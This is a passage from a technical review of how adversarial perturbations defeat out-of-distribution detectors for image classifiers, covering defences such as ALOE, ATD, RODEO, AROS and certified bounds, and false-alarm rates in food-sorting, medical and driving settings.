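| Pet breeds | 0.2% | 79.6% | 69.4% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 0% | 71.6% | 82.6% |

The attack worked every time against the model used to create it. The AUROC looks much better for the other model, but the detector still accepted most of the images.

These outliers began as random noise, though, and still look like patterned noise to a person. The experiment shows that attackers can build an image that a detector accepts with confidence, but not how easily they could disguise a photograph of, say, a fur seal. Inkawhich and colleagues leave attacks that start from natural images to future work.

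Their second attack makes the detector reject images of known classes. It changes a photograph so that its features move as far as possible from their original direction, and it needs no class names. With a budget of 16/255, perturbations computed on two CLIP models made a DINOv2 linear probe reject 79.2% of the pet photographs, up from the 5% its threshold would normally reject. When the attack also used a smaller DINOv2 model, the probe rejected 95.5%. It is surprising that the perturbations transfer so well, because CLIP and DINOv2 were pretrained very differently. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two have learned partly similar features.

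### Why better features didn't help

Pretraining rewards a network for telling natural images apart, but it doesn't limit how fast the features, or a score computed from them, can change when someone perturbs an image in an unnatural direction.

In the linear approximation, an outlier is safe at budget ε only if

$$\varepsilon\, n\, w < t - s(x)$$

where t is the threshold. Ordinary tests depend only on the right-hand side, and in fact only on whether it is positive. Pretraining makes it positive for many more outliers, which is why AUROC improves. But if the gradients grow as much as the gap between outliers and the threshold, the outliers are no safer than before. Multiplying every score by 100 is the simplest example. It makes the gap 100 times wider and the gradients 100 times larger, and the attack works exactly as well.

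Several results fit this explanation. House numbers were easier to separate from CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10 images were, but no harder to disguise as CIFAR-100 images with a perturbation. CLIP with outlier names and MSP on the transformer had almost the same AUROC before the attack and very different AUROCs after it. A high AUROC on natural images is therefore a poor guide to how fast the detector's score changes between those images.

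Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that vision-language detectors are robust to common image noise. Inkawhich and colleagues found that random noise at 16/255 had very little effect on models that their attack defeated at the same budget. The calculation with 442,368 pixel values predicts both results, because a score can be stable in nearly every random direction and still change quickly in the one the attacker picks.

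The weakness extends beyond OOD scores to ordinary classification. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) attacked CLIP as a classifier on 16 datasets. Perturbations of size 1/255 cut its average accuracy from 61.5% to 2.7%. The paper also reports that fine-tuning CLIP on perturbed images makes it more robust but less accurate on ordinary ones. The gain in robustness supports the explanation, because this kind of training does reward stability.

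Other results show that the explanation is incomplete. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances use the same features, yet they ended 30 points apart on CIFAR-10, so how a detector combines the features also matters. The kind of pretraining may matter too. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images built on several pretrained networks. Against the detector that used DINOv2, neither PGD nor the paper's own attack succeeded more than 62% of the time. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compared two open vision-language models and found that better performance on standard benchmarks didn't necessarily mean greater robustness. That is consistent with robustness being a chance result of pretraining, which would make some networks more robust than others.

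Fort tested only pretrained networks, so we can't tell from those results whether or how pretraining changed detectors' vulnerability. A direct test would measure the gradients of the same score on networks with and without large-scale pretraining, and attack both. The problem predates Fort's work. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reports that ODIN, a detector based on the classifier's confidence, missed 97.4% of perturbed outliers at a budget of 16/255.

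### Newer models and harder test sets

Apparently, no one has published a test of perturbed outliers on DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, or one that perturbs the images in NINCO. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that work on vision-language detectors mostly does not address attacks. Recent robustness research often uses older models and other tasks. For example, *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests DINOv2 and the first SigLIP on tasks such as classification, depth estimation and captioning.

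Attacks on near outliers in general are more common. *HALO* (2025) attacks detectors on datasets from the OpenOOD suite, which includes near-OOD sets. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) reports that fDBD, a detector based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, had an AUROC of 30.4% on a CIFAR-100 benchmark under an attack at 4/255.

The closest measurement on a recent pretrained backbone comes from factory inspection. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) uses a small, frozen DINOv2 network to find defects in manufactured parts. The detector stores the features of every patch in four pictures of normal parts. It then scores a new picture by the largest distances between its patches and their nearest stored patches.

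This score is hard to attack because the nearest stored patch can change from one step to the next, which makes the gradient unreliable. That alone does not make a detector safe, because an attacker can use another model's gradient instead. Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distances and used its gradient. With 20 PGD steps at 8/255, the AUROC fell from 97.5% to 25.8% on one set of parts, from 91.2% to 24.9% on a second, and from 78.7% to 32.1% on a third.

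The drop isn't comparable with Fort's because the attack's budget was eight times larger and it altered the normal parts as well as the defective ones, pushing their scores in opposite directions. The outliers were also scratches and dents rather than new classes. Still, the result makes it unlikely that self-supervised features are robust by default. Using a larger version of DINOv2 didn't help. With a defense in place, the small version had an AUROC of 76.2% under attack, compared with 68.0% for the medium one and 69.8% for the large one. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that deeper networks amplify small changes in the image, though they don't measure this.

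The mechanism applies to any detector whose score an attacker can differentiate or approximate, so detectors built on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are probably vulnerable too, though it is unknown how large the perturbation would have to be. An attacker could gain a lot on NINCO, because the best detectors reject most of its unaltered outliers. Perturbing an image of a fur seal would usually be unnecessary, because most detectors already accept it.

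### Two tests that measure something else

Researchers also use the word "adversarial" for tests without disguised outliers, such as one that checks whether the detector notices when an attacker perturbs an image of a *known* class to make the classifier mislabel it. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues ran this test on 16 detectors in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024). The table gives AUROCs for three of them on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's label.

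| Detector | PGD at 4/255 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 65.1% |

PGD pushes an image so far into a wrong class that the classifier is usually more confident than on a normal photograph, so MSP fails. The same perturbation gives the image unusual features, so the Mahalanobis distance detects almost every case. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves little sign of the attack in the features.

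The attacker in the 99.95% test was trying to fool only the classifier, not the detector, so the result doesn't show that the Mahalanobis distance resists attacks. When Fort attacked the distance itself, on a different network and with a quarter of the budget, the distance detected outliers worse than chance.

The other test uses unaltered natural images selected because they fool a classifier, such as those in ImageNet-O. The set is fixed, so a network with better features can learn to reject the images in it. An attacker, however, can compute a new perturbation for each new detector.

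## Can detectors be made to withstand perturbation?

The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a network with perturbed images throughout its training and teach it to give the right output for them. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward this kind of stability. A detector's output has to be stable for outliers as well as known images, so most defences include perturbed versions of both in training.

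### Training on perturbed outliers

ALOE, a method from *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), combines adversarial training with outlier exposure. It chooses the network's weights θ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,U_K\big)$$

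L is the usual classification loss, U_K is the uniform distribution over the K known classes, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. Each inner maximum is an attack on the current network, in practice a few steps of PGD. The left-hand term trains the network to classify a perturbed sea lion as a sea lion. The right-hand term trains it to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given a perturbed outlier, so that MSP stays low.

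Without the right-hand term, the output can change quickly around outliers, where an attacker starts. *RODEO* tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained adversarially but without outliers. The classifier's average AUROC on several outlier sets fell from 80.5% to 18.9% under attack.

The weak point of this approach is that developers must choose the training outliers without knowing which ones will appear later. *RODEO* illustrates the problem with a simple model in which each input is a point in space. The known inputs are centred on the origin, the real outliers on a point a, and the training outliers on a point a′. All three groups have a variance of 1 in every direction. The best robust boundary lies halfway between the known inputs and the training outliers. If an attacker can move an input by a distance ε, the share of real outliers that get through is

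$$1-\Phi\!\left(\lVert a\rVert\cos\vartheta-\frac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\varepsilon\right)$$

where ϑ is the angle between a and a′, and Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the real outliers are 4 units away and ε is 0.5. If the training outliers are in the same place, 6.7% of the real ones get through. If the training outliers are in the same direction but 8 units away, the boundary is too far out and 69% get through. If they are 4 units away but at a right angle to the real ones, 99% get through. Good training outliers are therefore close to the known images and surround them on many sides.

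### Attacks on the whole detector

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2022) tested the defences available at the time with PGD attacks on the detector score, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, averaged over eight outlier sets that range from handwritten digits to birds.

| Detector | No attack | Known images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
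|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, MSP | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| OSAD, MSP | 69.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 15.4% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

OSAD adds layers that try to remove the perturbation, and HAT is a form of adversarial training that loses less accuracy. ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method. When both kinds of image were attacked, the best earlier defence reached only 41.5%, which is worse than chance. HAT did better than ALOE in this test even though HAT trains on no outliers, so adding outliers to the training data isn't enough by itself.

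Attacking both sides is a harder test than most of those described so far. In the linear approximation, a known image x still scores above an outlier x′ after the attack only if

$$s(x)-s(x')>\varepsilon\,n\,(w+w')$$

where w and w′ are the average absolute gradients at the two images. If these are about equal, the attacker can close twice as large a gap as by altering the outlier alone. Whether this is realistic depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants to slip an outlier past the detector has no reason to alter other people's images, but someone who wants to cause false alarms does.

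Several of these defences looked better in their original papers because the tests were weaker. The ALOE paper used a perturbation budget of only 1/255, and the OSAD paper attacked the classifier but not the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues perturbed OSAD's known images to attack either the classifier or the detector, and the results depended heavily on the target. When the attack targeted the classifier, classification accuracy dropped to 41.9% but the detector's AUROC was still 81.3%. When it targeted the detector, accuracy stayed at 77.7% but the AUROC fell to 54.4%.

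A test that targets the complete detector, including any defence, is called an *adaptive attack*, and only such tests are good evidence of robustness.

### Better training outliers

ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) generates some of its outliers to improve coverage. It uses a feature extractor that has already had adversarial training. A generator network produces artificial feature vectors, and a small discriminator learns to distinguish them from the features of known images. The generator, in turn, learns to produce features that the discriminator wrongly accepts. ATD also trains on real outliers, in this case photographs of food, and perturbs both these and the known images.

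ATD's robust feature extractor is essential. Replacing it with an ordinary one lowers the AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are attacked. ATD is also less robust when there are more known classes. On CIFAR-100, it scores 87.7% without an attack and 55.3% with one.

*RODEO* generates whole images. For each known class, it looks up words with similar meanings, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to real images of the class and uses an image generator to remove the noise while steering the result toward one of these words or descriptions. A filter discards images that still look like the known class. The detector is a classifier with one extra class for outliers, trained on perturbed versions of all its training images.

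In one set of tests, a single class is known and all the others in the dataset are outliers. The table compares detectors that differ only in the source of their training outliers. The attack is PGD with 1,000 steps, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for the larger head CT scans.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | Head CT, no attack | Head CT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
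| Random noise | 64.4% | 15.2% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 69.3% | 61.8% | 1.3% |
| *RODEO*'s generated images | 87.4% | 70.2% | 87.3% | 68.6% |

Ordinary ImageNet photographs work almost as well as generated images as training outliers for CIFAR-10, because they resemble CIFAR-10 images. They are useless for CT scans, because no everyday photograph is close to the known images. This fits the simple model, in which distant training outliers leave the boundary in the wrong place.

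On the same one-class CIFAR-10 test, *RODEO*'s AUROC falls 18 points, from 87.4% to 69.3%, under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. That is still much better than detectors whose AUROC falls to near zero.

ATD and *RODEO* do much worse when the outliers are near. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) retested both on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the only outlier set. Under attack, ATD reached 37.1% and *RODEO* 37.8%, compared with averages of about 69% for each in the original papers. They note that those averages included sets such as handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10. Mirzaei was also the first author of *RODEO*, so one of the method's own developers reported its lower score.

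### Making the features stable

Mirzaei and Mathis's own detector, AROS, tries to undo the effect of a perturbation inside the network. It begins with a feature extractor that has had adversarial training on the known classes, and passes the features z through a layer that moves them continuously according to a learned rule:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z)$$

A point z* where h(z*) = 0 is an *equilibrium*, because features that start there don't move. Now suppose an attack displaces the features from z* by a small amount u. Close to the equilibrium, the displacement follows

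$$\frac{du}{dt}\approx A\,u$$

where the matrix A contains the derivatives of h at z*. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the displacement shrinks toward zero and the equilibrium is stable. In one dimension with A = −1, it shrinks by a factor of e^−T after time T. AROS uses T = 5, which in this example would leave only 0.7% of the original displacement.

The training loss pushes h to have stable equilibria near the features of both known images and outliers. A final layer moves the two groups of equilibria apart and outputs the detection score. AROS needs no outlier images because it fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class and samples artificial outliers from the regions where the Gaussian's density is low.

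The next table gives AUROCs on the two CIFAR tests, without an attack and with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255 on both known images and outliers.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 known, no attack | CIFAR-10 known, attacked | CIFAR-100 known, no attack | CIFAR-100 known, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 43.6% | 1.3% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 57.5% | 12.1% |
| *RODEO* | 75.6% | 37.8% | 61.5% | 29.0% |
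| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 74.3% | 67.0% |
| AROS, pretrained Vision Transformer | 94.3% | 71.6% | 85.2% | 61.0% |

AROS more than doubles the best earlier score under attack in both directions, but it still misses many outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, its FPR@95 is 54.2% before the attack and 67.8% after.

In tests that changed one component at a time, AROS's robustness depended most on its stability loss. Replacing that loss with an ordinary classification loss lowers the score under attack on CIFAR-10 from 80.1% to 17.6%. Omitting adversarial training of the feature extractor lowers it to 56.7%, while replacing the carefully sampled artificial outliers with random noise lowers it only to 76.5%. The choice of training outliers apparently matters much less for AROS than for *RODEO*.

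The bottom row of the table, which is the most relevant to pretraining, uses a Vision Transformer adversarially trained on ImageNet. This pretraining raises the unattacked score by 6 to 11 points but lowers the attacked score by 6 to 8.5 points. So it recovers much of the performance on unattacked inputs that is lost in robust training, but it doesn't make AROS more robust.

Even that version scores 85.2% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, about 11 points below the fine-tuned transformer of 2021. But robust training doesn't always make ordinary detection worse. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one, using unaltered CIFAR-100 images as outliers. MSP rose from 87.2% on the standard network to 89.4% on the robust one, while the Mahalanobis distance fell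 from 83.6% to 67.4%.

Chen and colleagues also propose PRO, which perturbs each image to lower its detection score and uses the lowest score it finds. Outliers' scores tend to fall further than those of known images, which raised the AUROC on the robust network to 91.9%. In principle, the search could also undo an attack. If its range is at least as large as the attacker's budget, it includes the original outlier, so an exact search would never give the perturbed outlier a higher score than the original had without the search. But PRO's gradient steps may miss the lowest point, and the search also lowers the scores of known images.

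### How far to trust the AROS results

Stability theory doesn't guarantee that AROS will reject a perturbed outlier. The shift that a perturbation causes in the features shrinks only if the features start close enough to the right equilibrium, and a small change in pixels can move the features a long way before they reach the stable layer. Mirzaei and Mathis don't compute how large a perturbation each image can safely withstand, so the evidence that AROS is robust comes from the attacks they tried.

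A layer that shrinks displacements also shrinks gradients, and if the gradients become too small or inaccurate to guide an attack, PGD can fail even though a successful perturbation exists. Two of Mirzaei and Mathis's results are evidence against this explanation of AROS's robustness. AROS still scored 78.9% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, which includes a method that uses no gradients. Perturbations computed on other models at 16/255 left AROS with an AUROC of 82% to 85%, while PGD on AROS itself lowered it to 70.3% at the same budget. If AROS's gradients were useless, the perturbations from other models would probably have worked at least as well as PGD.

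The strongest attack in the paper, Adaptive AutoAttack, lowers AROS to 76.4% and 65.2% on the two CIFAR tests. It is a general-purpose attack that adapts its starting points and number of steps to each image. An attack designed for AROS might instead push an outlier's features toward those of a particular known image before they enter the stable layer, so that they settle at the wrong equilibrium. Mirzaei and Mathis ran all of the tests above themselves, and the history of ALOE and OSAD is a good reason to wait for attacks by other researchers before treating 80.1% as a measure of AROS's robustness.

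### Certified detection

Certified detection replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that none exists. For a given image x and budget ε, one computes an upper bound B(x) on the detector score:

$$B(x)\;\ge\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}s(x+\delta)$$

If B(x) is below the threshold, no perturbation within the budget can make the detector accept x, whatever method the attacker uses.

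One way to get such a bound is *interval bound propagation*. Each pixel value can lie anywhere between x_i − ε and x_i + ε. From these ranges, the method computes the range of every number in the next layer, and so on up to the score. The resulting bound is always valid but can be much too loose, because the method ignores how the numbers depend on one another. Suppose a network copies one input into two units and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but if the input ranges from −ε to ε, the method treats the two units as independent and gives the output a range from −2ε to 2ε. In a deep network, this looseness accumulates until the bound is useless, unless the network was trained to keep it tight.

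In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) therefore included the bound in the training loss, so that the network learns to have provably low confidence around its training outliers. Applying the bound to every outlier makes the classifier less accurate. Their method can apply it to only the easiest share of the outliers, which helps accuracy but probably leaves out the near ones.

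The same three researchers reduced the cost in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2022). They left the main classifier uncertified and added a small network that estimates the probability q(x) that an image is in-distribution. Only this small network needs a certificate. The final probability of class k is

$$p(k\mid x)=q(x)\,p_{\text{cls}}(k\mid x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

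where p_cls comes from the main classifier. Adding the same amount to every class doesn't change which one comes out on top, so the combined system predicts the same labels as the classifier alone. Its confidence can't exceed q(x) + (1 − q(x))/K. With 100 classes, if the certificate shows that q stays below 0.3 within the budget, the confidence stays below 0.307, however badly an attack misleads the main classifier.

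These guarantees apply to one image at a time, so they don't ensure that the detector will reject a new kind of outlier. They cover attacks that make outliers pass as known images, but not attacks that make the detector reject known images. No certificate is possible for an outlier that the detector already accepts. If an unaltered fur seal scores above the threshold, the bound is above it too. With the 2022 method, a near outlier can get a useful certificate only if the small network can distinguish it from the known classes by a comfortable margin.

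### Tests in which the attacker ignores the detector

Some recent detectors report robustness only against attacks on the classifier. One is *TriScore*, whose energy score corrects for each class's average logit. It adds two other signals. One estimates how close the image is to a change of label. If Δ is the gap between the top logit and the average of the next four, and g is the gradient of Δ with respect to the late features, the squared distance to the boundary is roughly

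$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}$$

The other signal compares the classifier's predictions for the image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped version. *TriScore* gives more weight to whichever signal is unusually high.

The detector's task, as in Lorenz and colleagues' test, is to flag photographs of known classes that an attacker has perturbed to fool the classifier. Averaged over ten attacks, *TriScore*'s AUROC was 62.1% on ResNet-50, 63.1% on ViT-B/16, 65.9% on Swin-T and 72.0% on RegNet. Each of the 15 other detectors scored 59.4% or lower on at least one of these networks.

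These scores are modest for a fairly easy test. An attacker who also knew about the detector could use the same perturbations or look for better ones, so a well-designed adaptive attack should only lower the results. The paper acknowledges that *TriScore* doesn't withstand attackers who target it, and reports that perturbations designed to fool it often also fooled MSP and the energy score. The 62.1% can't be compared with AROS's 67.0% because every image in the test shows a known class.

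Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. They compare each image with ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", in CLIP's feature space, and use 200 clean images to learn which similarities are normal. The method relies on CLIP's sensitivity to small perturbations. A simpler version, which only measures how far an image's features have moved in the typical direction, detects PGD perturbations at 8/255 with an AUROC of 89.2%, but DeepFool perturbations with an AUROC of only 66.8%.

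In these experiments, too, the attacks target separate classifiers, not CLIP. Inkawhich and colleagues showed that an attacker can steer CLIP's features almost at will. An attacker who knew about the ten phrases could probably keep an image's similarity to them normal while fooling the classifier.

### Near outliers at ImageNet scale

Mirzaei and Mathis also attacked AROS and three earlier defences, ALOE, ATD and RODEO, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes. The table shows AROS's AUROCs before and after an attack at 4/255 on both known images and outliers, alongside the best score under attack among the three earlier defences.

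| Outliers | AROS, no attack | AROS, attacked | Best of the other three, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 78.3% | 69.2% | 21.8% |
| iNaturalist | 84.6% | 75.3% | 19.4% |
| Places | 76.2% | 68.1% | 18.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 79.4% | 69.0% | 16.9% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 80.3% | 71.6% | 17.3% |

This shows that some robustness is possible at ImageNet scale, but with considerably worse ordinary detection. In *TriScore*'s experiments, plain MSP on a ResNet-50 scored 88.4% on iNaturalist and 82.4% on Textures, about four points above AROS on both, although the two papers may have used different selections of images. AROS also takes a long time to train, with its three stages taking about 430 hours on one graphics card for ImageNet.

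None of the five sets was built to contain close lookalikes of ImageNet classes. *TriScore* reports results on NINCO and SSB-hard, but with unaltered images. The closest thing to a near-OOD test of AROS on larger images uses brain scans. The known classes are people with normal cognition and people who report memory problems but perform normally on tests, and the outliers are four stages of decline up to Alzheimer's disease. AROS scores 80.9% without an attack and 61.7% under attack.

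Under attack on the CIFAR tests, AROS does only slightly worse on near outliers than on far ones, which is encouraging. But telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 mostly requires coarse distinctions, and the fine distinctions in NINCO are harder even without an attacker. Robust training wouldn't help with fur seals, which detectors already accept without an attack, but it could matter for the roughly five in six NINCO outliers that EVA02-L rejects. Researchers would need to run an adaptive attack on NINCO's images, and report results with and without it, to find out how many of these outliers a robust detector would still reject.

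## What do these failures mean for anomaly detection in safety settings?

In most safety settings, outliers are rare. Suppose a system screens a million images, 100 of which are outliers, and its threshold accepts 95% of the normal ones. It then raises false alarms on 5% of the 999,900 normal images, or 49,995. The number of outliers it catches depends on how closely they resemble the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured a best FPR@95 (the share of outliers accepted at this threshold) of 16.9% for EVA02-L on NINCO, at which the system would catch about 83 of the 100 outliers. On Fi-ImageNet-1k the figure was 65.0%, at which it would catch 35.

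Only about one alarm in 600 is real in the first case, and one in 1,400 in the second. A person who spent ten seconds on each flagged image would need almost 140 hours to check them all. A better detector would hardly change this, because even one that caught all 100 outliers at this threshold would raise 500 alarms per outlier.

The only way to get far fewer false alarms is to use a stricter threshold, which also catches fewer outliers. To estimate how many fewer, suppose that the scores of normal images and of outliers follow two bell curves of equal width. If the detector flags a share α of the normal images, the share of outliers it catches is

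$$\text{catch}(\alpha)=\Phi\!\left(d-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)$$

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An FPR@95 of 16.9% gives a d of about 2.60, and 65.0% gives about 1.26.

| Normal images accepted | False alarms | Caught, if as hard as NINCO | Share of alarms that are real | Caught, if as hard as Fi-ImageNet-1k | Share of alarms that are real |
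|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,995 | 83 | 0.2% | 35 | 0.07% |
| 99% | 9,999 | 61 | 0.6% | 14 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 31 | 3% | 3 | 0.3% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 13 | 12% | 1 | 0.7% |

The bell curves imply an AUROC of 96.7% on NINCO, which matches the measured value. This match doesn't confirm the lower rows, because they depend on the few normal images with the lowest scores. Odd or mislabeled images could easily make that group larger than a bell curve predicts.

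Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. If a real alarm brings a benefit B and a false one costs C, the alarms are worth having on balance only if the share that is real exceeds

$$\frac{C}{B+C}$$

With the 95% threshold and outliers like NINCO's, using the detector makes sense only if catching one outlier is worth about 600 false alarms. That may be reasonable when screening suitcases for weapons, but not when checking almonds for stray peanuts.

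*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates this break-even point for a monitor that flags faulty steps in a language model's reasoning. A false flag can make the model abandon a correct line of thought. For Llama-3.1-8B, 56% to 59% of flags had to be right before flagging did more good than harm. Another model could benefit even when fewer than 30% of the flags were right.

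### Sorting food

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured the effect of a stricter threshold on an industrial task. They photographed more than three million items, including nuts, grains, glass and stones, falling through a prototype sorting machine. They trained small networks on four sorting tasks, the narrowest with seven classes of almond products and the broadest with 324 foods. They used foods from outside the task as near outliers and non-food items as far outliers.

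A factory can't afford to throw away one good item in twenty, so Krumpl and colleagues also report FPR@99, the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 99% of good items. The table averages results over the four tasks and two networks for five of their 22 detectors.

| Detector | Other foods, FPR@95 | Other foods, FPR@99 | Non-food items, FPR@95 | Non-food items, FPR@99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
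| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 66.8% | 32.4% | 56.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 68.3% | 36.9% | 58.3% |
| SCALE | 60.9% | 80.7% | 46.6% | 70.2% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 82.5% |

GRAM, which checks how features in the network's intermediate layers vary together, did best. If 100 of a million items were stray foods, the stricter threshold would cut GRAM's false alarms from 49,995 to 9,999, but GRAM would catch 45 of the stray foods instead of 64. The bell-curve estimate predicts 38, which is somewhat too low for this detector. MSP would catch 12 instead of 31, as the estimate predicts.

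Some of the remaining errors involve close lookalikes. On the almond task, GRAM accepted 79.4% of blanched peanuts at the 95% threshold. But it also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which a person could easily tell from almonds. A detector can miss objects that don't look like near outliers to people, as with the gramophones in NINCO.

Krumpl and colleagues trained the same small ConvNeXt on the almond task from scratch and from ImageNet-pretrained weights, with mixed results. Pretraining lowered ViM's FPR@95 on other foods from 84.1% to 30.7%. GRAM's rose slightly on other foods, from 35.0% to 36.7%, and from 22.4% to 40.2% on non-food items. A larger pretrained ConvNeXt with ViM had the lowest FPR@95 on other foods, at 23.4%.

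CLIP did far worse, classifying only 34.7% of the almond products correctly even with improved prompts. MCM accepted 96.1% of the other foods. On synthetic images such as noise and plain colors, MCM's AUROC was 9.6%, so it usually scored them as more almond-like than real almonds. Krumpl and colleagues think CLIP's pretraining data contained few images of this kind. A vision-language model that separates ImageNet classes well may be of little use in a specialized field.

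### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks. In the first, a classifier looks for dividing cells in tissue slides, and the near outliers come from other kinds of tumor. In the second, a classifier recognizes instruments in gallbladder operations, and the near outliers show instruments from other datasets. In the third, a classifier separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its near outliers include scans with strokes or tumors, as well as CT scans, which the classifier had not seen in training. The first three columns give AUROCs on near outliers.

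| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical instruments | Brain scans | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 12.0% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 51.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 91.7% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 92.3% |

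MSP is close to useless here. When the surgical classifier labeled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for instruments from its own dataset and 94% for instruments from robotic operations on pigs.

Much of the strong performance of the detector in the top row comes from covariate shift. The detector combines distances from every layer of the network, including early ones that respond to edges and colors. On the tissue slides, it separated out cells from a different species, scanner and institution almost perfectly, but it did much worse when only the cell type changed. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned its layer weights on outliers from the same collections as the test outliers, an advantage a hospital might not have.

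This sensitivity could be a serious problem in practice. On brain scans, the same detector separated scans of familiar conditions from scans of the same conditions taken with other equipment or settings, with an AUROC of 100%. If a hospital set the threshold on its old scanner and then bought a new one, the false alarm rate could rise from 5% to nearly 100%. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detecting such changes is useful, since the classifier may also be unreliable on them. But a single message that the scanner has changed would be more useful than an alarm for every patient.

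### Do rankings from ImageNet carry over?

Both studies found that the rankings of detection methods on ImageNet mostly do not carry over to food and medical images. On the OpenOOD version of ImageNet, methods that reshape the network's activations, such as SCALE and ASH, are among the best. On food and medical images, detectors that measure distances or other statistics of the features do better. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may make the features of known images easier to describe. Krumpl and colleagues give a similar explanation, that classes in their data are much better separated, relative to their spread, than in ImageNet. The advantage of the feature-based methods shrinks on the task with 324 foods, where the activation-based methods overtake several of them.

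The contrast with ImageNet may depend partly on the network. On the large pretrained networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, feature-based detectors often do best on ImageNet too.

Even within the feature-based group, the ranking of detectors changes between datasets. The relative Mahalanobis distance was one of the safest choices on ImageNet, but it performs far worse than the plain version on brain scans. One possible reason is that the scan classifier has only two classes. The relative score discounts the features a class shares with the training data as a whole, and with two classes, nearly all features may be shared. A developer therefore has to test detectors on images from the intended setting, ideally with the kinds of outlier that matter there.

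Neither benchmark covers driving, where the base-rate problem takes a different form. A camera recording ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that flags 5% of normal frames would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so many of these alarms would come in runs, and requiring several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm would remove only the isolated ones. This rule also wouldn't catch an unfamiliar object that the detector accepts as normal in every frame. A person can't review the alarms before the car has to react, and unnecessary braking is itself risky.

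### Where is an attacker plausible?

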